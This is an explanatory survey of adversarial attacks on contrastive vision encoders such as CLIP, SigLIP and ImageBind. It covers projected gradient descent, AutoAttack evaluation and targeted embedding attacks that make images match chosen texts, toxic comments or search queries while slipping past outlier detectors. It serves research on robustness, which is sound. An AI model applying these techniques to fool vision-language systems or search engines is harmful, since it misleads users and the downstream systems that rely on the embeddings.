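# Adversarial examples in CLIP and other contrastive vision encoders, and the geometry of their embedding spaces

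## What a contrastive encoder does and what an adversarial perturbation is

A contrastive encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, called its embedding. An image and a sentence describing it get vectors that point in similar directions. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Image search, text-to-image generators and chatbots that accept pictures all build on such encoders, and the embedding is often the only information about the picture that the rest of the system receives.

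That makes errors in the embedding serious, and an attacker can cause them on purpose. The attacker can change every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice, and so give the photograph an embedding typical of a truck. Researchers have known for more than a decade that image classifiers have this weakness. Contrastive encoders share it, but they differ in that anyone can measure the distances and angles between their embeddings, and an attack on one encoder can cause errors in every system built on it.

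### Two encoders and one sphere

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried both a convolutional network (ResNet) and a Vision Transformer as the image encoder. A Vision Transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 give the Vision Transformer's size (base or large) and its patch width in pixels. The text encoder is a transformer that turns a sentence into a single vector.

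The two networks produce vectors of different kinds, so a learned matrix after each one maps its output into a shared space with a fixed number of dimensions. A last step, normalisation, divides each vector by its own length. Every embedding then has length 1 and lies on the surface of a sphere, where only its direction carries information. (Some downstream systems, including many chatbots, take the image vector without this last step, and for them its length counts too.)

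Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are on the sphere. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

### The contrastive loss and its temperature

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They had first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Training it only to match each image in a batch with its caption was far more efficient.

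The training objective that expresses this task has the name InfoNCE. Take a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and let $a_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for matching images to captions is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$. A second term of the same form matches captions to images, and the full loss is the average of the two. Training can lower the loss by raising the similarity of the true pair or by lowering the similarity of the false ones. Only relative similarity matters, so a matching image and text do not have to be close in absolute terms. In practice they are not close, because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, which is known as the modality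 gap.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a given difference in similarity affects the probabilities. A low temperature magnifies small differences until the best match has nearly all the probability, while a high one flattens them. CLIP learns its temperature along with its other parameters. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that it starts at 0.07 and ends near 0.01. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable, so the temperature cannot fall below 0.01. If one caption's cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's, it is about 1.15 times as probable at a temperature of 0.07 and 2.7 times as probable at 0.01.

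### Zero-shot classification, and how narrow the margins are

CLIP can sort images into categories without a classifier trained on those categories, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each category, typically "a photo of a" followed by the category's name, and encodes the texts. CLIP predicts the category whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of them.

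Suppose the picture shows a cat and the user offers three labels. The similarities below are invented, but of a realistic size.

| Label | Cosine similarity | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | 0.27 | 46.0% | 87.9% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.25 | 34.5% | 11.9% |
| a photo of a truck | 0.21 | 19.5% | 0.2% |

The image embedding is at an angle of between 74 and 78 degrees to all three label embeddings. Its cosine similarity to "cat" is only 0.02 higher than to "dog" and 0.06 higher than to "truck", but CLIP's final temperature makes the answer look confident. A perturbation that lowers the similarity to "cat" by slightly more than 0.01 and raises the similarity to "dog" by the same amount changes the answer.

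Similarities measured in CLIP are on the same scale as these numbers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a natural image typically scores only about 0.3 against a general prompt that describes it, such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25 against the same prompts. Because the margin is narrow, the embedding need not move far to change a label. How easy the encoder is to attack also depends on how far a small change in the pixels can move the embedding.

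### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers limit the size of the alteration with a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). For zero-shot CLIP, *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines an image $z$ as adversarial for an image $x$ with true label $y$ if the label with the highest cosine similarity to $z$ is not $y$, $z - x$ has a size of at most ε, and $z$ is still a valid image.

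The size of the difference can be measured in several ways. Most work on CLIP uses the maximum-change norm ($\ell_\infty$), under which an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows up to four steps in either direction. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) instead limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot if the rest change little.

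Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, uses 8/255 for the maximum-change norm and 0.5 for the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10 test images, which are 32 by 32 pixels. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of such an image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 budget.

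The leaderboard's budget for the larger ImageNet pictures is 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible and think a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. Both norms approximate human perception only crudely. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can exceed either budget, though nobody would see a difference. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance within a budget as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

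An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. A targeted attack on an ordinary classifier has to aim for one of a fixed list of labels, but an attack on a contrastive encoder can aim for the embedding of any sentence or any other picture.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sets out the usual scale, which runs from white-box (the attacker knows the model and its defences completely) through grey-box and black-box to no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). The main practical difference is whether the attacker can compute the gradient, which describes how the output would respond to a change in each pixel. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate it directly. Someone who sees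 only the outputs has to estimate it from many queries, or else attack a surrogate, a similar model they can inspect, and hope that the attack also works on the target model.

Researchers mostly evaluate in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of robustness. This setting is also realistic for CLIP, because OpenAI published the weights. If a company uses the published encoder, an attacker can download it even when the rest of the company's system is secret.

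### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means calculating how the loss depends on the weights and adjusting the weights to lower it. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels, usually to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it, in slightly simplified notation, as

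$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction makes the correct label $y$ less likely. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. The attack repeats this step many times. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label into the loss and takes steps that decrease the loss.

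PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss has many local maxima as a function of the pixels. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. The conjecture did not address how often a given implementation of PGD fails to reach these maxima.

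### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, and calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for budgets of the kind above, even for a network with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. A better attack may fool the model on more of these images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

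The overestimates can be large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of them to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stalls. When they divided one supposedly robust model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, PGD began to work. CLIP's temperature also divides the scores by a constant, so a cross-entropy attack on CLIP may appear stronger or weaker depending on whether the evaluator includes the temperature.

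Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- PGD with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and so does not depend on gradients at all.

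Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

Plain CLIP shows the same effect. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, tested the ViT-B/32 version on 15 datasets with a budget of only 1/255. Only the attack differs between the last two columns.

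| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 10.6% | 4.1% |
| STL-10 | 97.2% | 38.5% | 16.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 64.9% | 7.2% | 2.7% |

Larger encoders do no better when the perturbation budget is slightly larger. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP on 13 zero-shot datasets with a budget of 2/255. The first two attacks in AutoAttack reduced its average accuracy from 73.1% to 0.0%.

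For an undefended encoder, the upper bound on robust accuracy is already near zero, so a stronger attack could lower it only slightly. Stronger attacks matter much more when someone proposes a defence and reports high robust accuracy, and AutoAttack is then the minimum test. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also calls for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence, and for reporting clean accuracy, since a defence can increase robustness by making the model less accurate on unperturbed images.

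### The first attacks on CLIP, and the encoders now in use

In January 2021, within about a week of CLIP's release, Fort showed in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that the model was vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Fort used CLIP to classify CIFAR-10 images, obtained 87.37% clean accuracy, and then changed the predicted labels at will by following the gradient, typically in fewer than a hundred steps. The perturbations still worked when the wording of the labels changed. An airplane altered to read as "frog" also read as "toad" when the list of labels contained that word instead, and an image altered towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Fort concluded that the altered image looks like the broad concept to the model, and does not exploit a quirk of one label. The evidence was a handful of examples,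 with weaker results for vaguer descriptions, but it suggested that the perturbations had moved the image's embedding.

Two months later OpenAI showed that CLIP can also be fooled by a handwritten label stuck on an object, because the model reads the label. Such typographic attacks are visible and exploit CLIP's intended ability to read text. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort tested the two kinds of attack against each other. Adding a sticker with the correct class name to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images raised accuracy to 100%, yet small pixel perturbations still easily changed the predicted class. They often failed only when Fort confined them to the area of the sticker.

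Researchers have done most of this work on CLIP, but many newer systems use a related encoder, SigLIP. According to *Firebolt-VL* (2026), SigLIP replaces the softmax in the contrastive loss with a sigmoid, so each image-text pair is classified separately as a match or not, whereas InfoNCE scores each pair relative to the other captions in the batch. Its successor, SigLIP 2, is the vision encoder for the models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) and holds the top nine places in a ranking of encoders for such models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

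*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including CLIP, versions of CLIP hardened against pixel attacks, BLIP-2 and SigLIP 2, which did best overall. The tests used misleading written labels, naturally difficult photographs and odd generated scenes, so a good score is not evidence that a model resists pixel perturbations. The hardened versions of CLIP did worse than the original on some of these tests.

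## How an image's embedding is moved to a chosen target

Fort's early attacks on CLIP aimed at a label and moved the embedding as a by-product. A targeted embedding attack instead starts from a chosen target embedding and searches for a small perturbation that brings the image's embedding close to it. The target can be the embedding of a sentence, another image or, in encoders that accept sound, a recording. Target similarity is the cosine similarity between the attacked image's embedding and the target.

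Attacks that move an image's representation toward a chosen target predate CLIP. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues perturbed one picture until a neural network's internal representation of it resembled that of a different picture. Their method needs a target picture and a choice of layer, but no target label, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). When Sabour and colleagues converted the manipulated representations back into images, the results looked like the target picture. In a contrastive encoder, the natural representation to attack is the final embedding, because downstream systems use it.

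### How it differs from similar attacks

An untargeted attack only pushes an embedding away from its original position. Several earlier attacks on contrastive encoders did this by raising the contrastive loss. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* that such attacks give the attacker no control over where the embedding ends up.

Pushing an image's embedding away from its original position is much easier than moving it to a chosen target. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tried both attacks on the image encoders of four open vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures. With a budget of 0.05 of the full pixel range (about 13/255), the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the model's description for at least 93% of images. The targeted attack produced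 a description of the intended picture for 2% to 41% of images, depending on the model.

An attack on an image's embedding does not depend on any classifier, whereas an attack on a single classifier's label follows the gradient of that classifier's loss and so may not work on other systems. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, note that every downstream system that uses the embedding will process an image with a matched embedding as if it were the target. The attacker does not need to know which systems those are. Zhang, Jha and colleagues give the example of an application that describes photographs aloud and accepts no text. An attacker can still use a sentence as the target by submitting a photograph whose embedding is close to the sentence's embedding.

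Typographic attacks use visible words in the picture, and backdoor attacks tamper with the encoder during training so that it later responds wrongly to a trigger. In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) contrast BadEncoder, a backdoor attack, with their own method, which changes the input but not the encoder.

### The objective and one step towards it

Let $f$ be the image encoder, $x$ the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $t$ the target embedding. Zhang, Jha and colleagues minimise one minus the cosine similarity:

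$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The loss is 0 when the embedding and the target point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Some researchers instead minimise the squared distance between the embeddings. This is equivalent when both vectors have length 1, because the squared distance is then twice the loss. Without normalisation, the squared distance also penalises a difference in length. At 16/255, Dou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% of images with normalisation and 94% without.

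The attacker computes the target embedding once, then runs projected gradient descent on the image, using similarity to the target in place of a classification loss. At each step, the attacker encodes the current image and uses backpropagation to calculate how quickly the similarity would change as each pixel value increases. ImageBind, one of the encoders in these tests, takes 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 in three colours) and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

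Suppose a pixel's red value was 120 in the original image and the budget is 4/255, so the value must stay between 116 and 124. It has risen to 123, its rate is positive, and the step size is 2. The next step moves it to 125, and the projection brings it back to 124.

The difficult part is finding the gradient. Written with the squared distance, as Salman and colleagues do, it is approximately

$$J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-t\big)$$

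where $J$, the Jacobian, is the table of how each number in the embedding responds to each pixel value. The bracket is the displacement that still separates the image from its target, and multiplying by $J^{\top}$ converts it into directions for the pixels. A label attack has the same structure, except that the classifier's loss determines the displacement.

The calculation takes little compute because the attacker runs only the image encoder, not the language model. In the four vision-language models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the image encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, and the language model held most of the rest.

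### How close attacked images come

Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested the attack on two encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, with full access to their gradients. ImageBind places images, text, sound and several other kinds of input in one space, and its image encoder was initialized from CLIP's. AudioCLIP adds sound to a ResNet version of CLIP. The team paired each of 100 random ImageNet images with a random label, written as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. An attack succeeded if zero-shot classification returned the target label. The angles below are calculated from the similarities.

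| Image and text | ImageBind: similarity | Angle | Success | AudioCLIP: similarity | Angle | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, true label | 0.29 | 73° | 67%* | 0.14 | 82° | 27%* |
| Unaltered image, random target | 0.09 | 85° | 0% | 0.07 | 86° | 1% |
| Attacked at 1/255 | 0.57 | 55° | 93% | 0.36 | 69° | 90% |
| Attacked at 4/255 | 0.87 | 30° | 100% | 0.65 | 49° | 100% |
| Attacked at 8/255 | 0.92 | 22° | 100% | 0.73 | 43° | 100% |
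| Attacked at 16/255 | 0.96 | 17° | 100% | 0.78 | 38° | 100% |
| Attacked at 32/255 | 0.97 | 14° | 100% | 0.81 | 36° | 100% |

*Share of unaltered images that received their true label.

In ImageBind, the embedding of an unaltered photograph is typically 73 degrees from that of the text naming its contents. An attack can move the embedding of a photograph of something else to 55 degrees from that text with pixel changes of 1/255, and to 17 degrees with changes of 16/255. With the smallest changes, attacked photographs receive the target label 93% of the time, whereas unaltered photographs receive their true label 67% of the time.

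Most of the movement happens at small perturbation budgets. On ImageBind, raising the budget from 0 to 1/255 adds 0.48 to the average similarity to the target, while doubling it from 16/255 to 32/255 adds only 0.01. The larger budgets make little difference to classification, since every attack had succeeded by 4/255.

The similarity at which the curve flattens differs between encoders and between kinds of input. AudioCLIP levels off near 0.8. Thermal images on ImageBind reached only 0.42 at 16/255. The attack on them still succeeded every time, but the test was easy, since it had only two labels and genuine pairs scored just 0.08. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suggest that thermal images give the attacker fewer values to change because they have one channel, while colour images have three.

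### What counts as reaching the target

A downstream system treats some set of embeddings as the target concept. This set is the target region, and its shape depends on the system. For zero-shot classification the shape is simple. If $z$ is the image embedding, $c_t$ the embedding of the target label and $c_j$ that of any other label, the attack succeeds when

$$z\cdot c_t > z\cdot c_j \quad\text{for every } j\neq t$$

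Each of these inequalities divides the sphere into two halves, and the target region is the set of points that satisfy all of them. The condition does not require a minimum similarity. The region extends far enough from the label's own embedding to include photographs at 73 degrees from it.

A second experiment by Zhang, Jha and colleagues shows that an image's embedding need not move very close to its target for zero-shot classification to give the target label. The attacker could not compute gradients, so it searched by querying the encoder and stopped once the target label appeared. On ImageBind, 98% of the images succeeded, with an average similarity to the target of 0.26, slightly below that of genuine pairs. On AudioCLIP, a similarity of 0.17 was enough for all of them to succeed.

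The same images failed almost completely when the downstream system was BindDiffusion, which generates a picture from an ImageBind embedding. Zhang, Jha and colleagues ran a standard classifier on the generated pictures. The table combines these results with those of the gradient attack. All attacks had a budget of 16/255.

| Target similarity on ImageBind | Zero-shot classification | Generated picture: target ranked first | Generated picture: target in first five |
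|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (search stopped early) | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.37 (search continued) | 98% | 38% | 58% |
| 0.96 (gradients) | 100% | 64% | 92% |

BindDiffusion produced a picture whose top-ranked label was correct only 42% of the time when given the embeddings of unaltered photographs, so 64% is a high score. The classifier uses only the order of the similarities, whereas the generator builds a whole picture from the embedding, so any remaining trace of the original content can appear in it.

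No formula describes which embeddings make a generator produce the target content, so researchers can map this region only by trying embeddings and checking the output. Its shape is more complicated than a disc around the target. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) found that captioning success on ImageBind fell from 48% to 45% as similarity to the target rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

In a search engine, the region that the embedding must reach depends on the other pictures in the collection, because an attacked picture comes first only if it is more similar to the user's query than all the others are. Genuine matches have a similarity of only around 0.3, so an attacked picture at 0.9 outranks them all if the user types the sentence that the attacker aimed for.

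An attacker who does not know the downstream system does not know the boundaries of its target region, so the safest choice is to move the image's embedding as close as possible to one that is certainly inside that region. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on ten encoders, including SimCLR and MoCo, which learn from images without captions. They trained a separate network to perturb any picture so that its embedding approached that of one fixed "threat image". They counted an attack as successful only if a downstream classifier, unknown to the attacker, gave the perturbed picture and the threat image the same label.

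When both the perturbing network and the classifier used CIFAR-10 pictures, success averaged 100%. The average fell to 61% when the classifier had to recognise ten kinds of animal in a different dataset, with individual encoders ranging from 21% to 98%. Training the perturbing network on pictures from that dataset brought the average back to 98%. This shows that perturbations could move embeddings into the classifiers' regions, and that the earlier failures came mostly from the network's difficulty with pictures unlike those it had trained on.

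### A text, a picture or several examples as the target

An attacker who wants the encoder to treat an image as a tiger can move the image's embedding toward that of a sentence about a tiger or that of a tiger photograph. These two targets are far apart on the sphere because of the modality gap, and which works better depends on the downstream system.

Dou and colleagues argue for using an image embedding as the target instead of a text embedding. Their attack, CrossFire, turns the target text into an image with a text-to-image generator and uses that image's embedding as the target. They compared it on ImageBind with the attack of Zhang, Jha and colleagues, which uses the text's embedding directly. At 16/255, BindDiffusion produced the target from 98% of the attacked images with an image target and from 51% with a text target. For PandaGPT, which writes text from ImageBind embeddings, the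 figures were 87% and 47%. A likely reason is that these generators learned mainly from image embeddings, so a text embedding is an unusual input for them. The test was narrow, because the only target text for attacks on images was "A huge tiger", and an attack counted as successful if a classifier chose "A tiger" from a list of ten animals.

Similarities to a picture and to a text are also on different scales. Before any attack, the photographs in this test had an average similarity of 0.42 to the tiger picture and 0.03 to the tiger sentence.

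The ranking reverses for systems that compare images with text. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of target on ImageBind and two similar encoders, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, with a budget of 8/255. They evaluated the attacks on wordings the attacker had not used, since a real attacker seldom knows exactly what a user will type. The table gives averages over the three encoders and two datasets per task.

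| Target | Zero-shot classification | Search: attacked image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Picture made from the text (CrossFire) | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| One text | 93.2% | 46.5% |
| Several texts (Proxy Targeted Attack) | 98.3% | 77.7% |

Geometry may explain the zero result for search. An attack that perfectly matches a tiger photograph's embedding gives the image the same similarity to the query as that photograph, about 0.3, and the collection may hold many real photographs with similarity as high or higher. Targeting the query's text embedding instead avoids this problem.

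An image moved toward the embedding of a single text can match related texts poorly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show an image that ranks first for "A photo of an elephant" but drops sharply for "A walking elephant". This seems to conflict with Fort's finding that perturbations survive a change of wording, but the loss depends on how much the text varies. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' classification results, rewording the label reduced success only modestly. Attacks made at 4/255 with the standard ImageNet prompt succeeded 99.6% of the time with that prompt, 95.2% with random words added and 80.5% with 80 varied templates such as "a drawing of the". Search queries vary far more than these prompts, and the loss there is large.

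Their remedy, the Proxy Targeted Attack, aims for several example texts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_j\big)$$

If embeddings have length 1, an image's average similarity to several texts equals the dot product of its embedding with the average text embedding. Aiming for several texts therefore means aiming for their centre, where the peculiarities of individual sentences partly cancel out. A few dozen example texts were enough. In one test, the attacker knew only that the user's query would contain the word "boat". On ImageBind, the attacked image ranked first for 70% of such queries, compared with 12.5% when the attack aimed for a single text.

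The Proxy Targeted Attack has an optional second term that penalises distance from real images of the target concept. An attack that targets only text moves the embedding to a part of the sphere where ordinary images do not occur, so simple outlier detectors can catch it. Such detectors reduced the single-text attack's average success in classification from 93% to 20%. With the second term, the Proxy Targeted Attack still averaged 84% against them. These averages cover only a handful of target categories per dataset, such as "rifle", "bear" and "tree frog".

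### Targets that an attack cannot reach

No image can be close to everything in a widely scattered set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured the average similarity between texts for the same target and found 0.78 for classification prompts but only 0.40 for search queries. The highest average similarity that any single embedding can have to a large set is roughly the square root of these figures, or about 0.88 and 0.63. They also derive how close an embedding can come to a set of texts if it must stay near genuine images to avoid detection. The smallest possible average squared distance is

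$$\big(\max\{\|\Delta\|-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\;0\}\big)^2+\sigma_T$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the spread of the target texts and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the matching images. $\Delta$ is the gap vector from the mean image embedding to the mean text embedding, and $\beta$ is the largest average squared distance from genuine images that escapes detection. If $\beta$ is large enough, the first term vanishes and only the spread of the texts remains. If the detector is strict, $\beta$ is small and part of the gap remains. The formula assumes that the attacker can put the embedding anywhere in the space, so it does not account for the limits that the pixel budget imposes.

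Nobody has found a text that an image cannot be altered to match when it is the only target. Salman and colleagues tried 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (words or pieces of words) on ImageBind. For every comment, they could alter ImageNet images so that the encoder assigned them to that comment and not to another. They set no fixed limit on the size of the changes. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.09 of the full range (about 23/255) for the one-token comments and 0.03 (about 8/255) for the three-token comments. Zhang, Jha and colleagues could match images to every random ImageNet label they tested, on both encoders, with a limit of 4/255.

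No attack in these tests reached a label's exact embedding, which is harder than reaching the label's region. The average similarity on ImageBind stayed at 0.97 even with a budget of 32/255, and Sawai and Zhou report that some of their attacks ran out of steps before reaching the highest similarity levels.

The clearest failures are those of Zini and colleagues, who paired 1,000 random photographs with random target photographs. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 of the pixel range helped most on Qwen2.5-VL, where success rose from 9% to 25%. Success rose by only three to five percentage points on Granite-Vision and FastVLM, and stayed at about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The targets this attack missed on Phi-3.5-Vision may still be reachable. Untargeted attacks on the same encoder succeeded at least 93% of the time, so its embeddings move easily, and if the budget had been the obstacle, quadrupling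 it should have helped. The attack ran for 50 steps, while Zhang, Jha and colleagues used 7,500. Chatbots of this kind also tend to read a grid of vectors from the encoder rather than a single summary vector, which gives the attacker far more to match.

Proving that an image's embedding cannot be moved to a given target requires a mathematical certificate, and Zhang, Jha and colleagues knew of no multi-modal encoder that had one.

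## Why a small change in pixels is enough

Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 can bring a photograph's embedding closer to an unrelated label than photographs normally are to their own. Researchers have proposed many explanations for why neural networks are so sensitive to small changes, but have not agreed on one. The four most relevant to CLIP attribute this sensitivity to the large number of pixels, to patterns in the images, to the way networks store concepts, and to the shape of the set of images that a network accepts as one concept. All four could be partly true. Most of the experiments used ordinary classifiers, and only a few measured CLIP itself.

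### Many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε raises the output most by adding ε to the values with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. Each change raises the output, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. A linear model with enough inputs therefore has adversarial examples. The same is true of a deep network if it responds almost linearly to small changes.

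On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Suppose that the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With random signs, most of the changes cancel out and the output typically moves by about 1.5. With the best signs nothing cancels, and it moves by about 470. For $n$ values, the ratio between the two is

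$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

which is about 310 here and about 44 for a 32 by 32 image. This would explain why an attack works when random noise of the same strength has no visible effect.

There is good evidence that a network's vulnerability depends on its number of input values. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) studied many standard architectures before training. They proved that, with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, the largest change in the loss that the gradient predicts grows with the square root of the number of input values. It is therefore seven times as large for a 224 by 224 image as for a 32 by 32 one. For trained networks, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to construct as images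 get larger, across many datasets and architectures. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as image size increased. The experiments do not establish whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

The assumption that networks respond linearly is much weaker. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far it holds for seven trained encoders, including CLIP ViT-B/16, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used each image's Jacobian to predict how the embedding would move, and compared the prediction with the real movement as the perturbation grew. They recorded the perturbation size at which the two first differed by more than 10%, either in squared length or in direction. Their unit is the gray level, a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel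 value, which equals the perturbation of length 1.5 from the calculation above.

The encoders behave much like the linear model when perturbations are extremely small. According to the Jacobian, a perturbation in an encoder's most sensitive direction moves the embedding about 130 to 220 times as far as one of the same size in a random direction, but this prediction soon fails as perturbations grow.

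| Encoder | Training | Linear range, random directions (gray levels) | Linear range, most sensitive direction (gray levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 0.05 | 0.0066 or less |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 0.17 | 0.0066 or less |
| ResNet-50 | labelled images | 0.15 | 0.0066 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | labelled images | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | images alone | 0.31 | 0.035 |

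The figures are medians, and 0.0066 was the smallest perturbation that Szymkowiak and colleagues tried. Rounding pixel values in ordinary image files introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels. CLIP's linear range in random directions was the shortest of the seven, at about a sixth of that error.

Beyond this range, the most sensitive direction loses most of its advantage over random ones. When the pixels changed by about one gray level in that direction, CLIP's embedding moved only about 2.4% as far as the Jacobian predicted. When they changed in random directions, it moved up to 2.8 times as far as predicted. If these medians are a fair guide, a change in the most sensitive direction now moves the embedding between one and five times as far as a random change of the same size, down from more than a hundred times.

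Attacks still succeed at 1/255 because they can change direction along the way. Projected gradient descent recalculates the gradient after every step, so it needs the linear approximation only to point roughly the right way. Szymkowiak and colleagues show this with DeepFool, an attack that treats a classifier as linear, steps to where the nearest boundary should be, and repeats. If the classifier were linear, the first step would always change the label. On four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for 8.5% to 39.4% of images. The median number of steps was one when the first step stayed within the linear range, and three or four when it was more than ten times that range.

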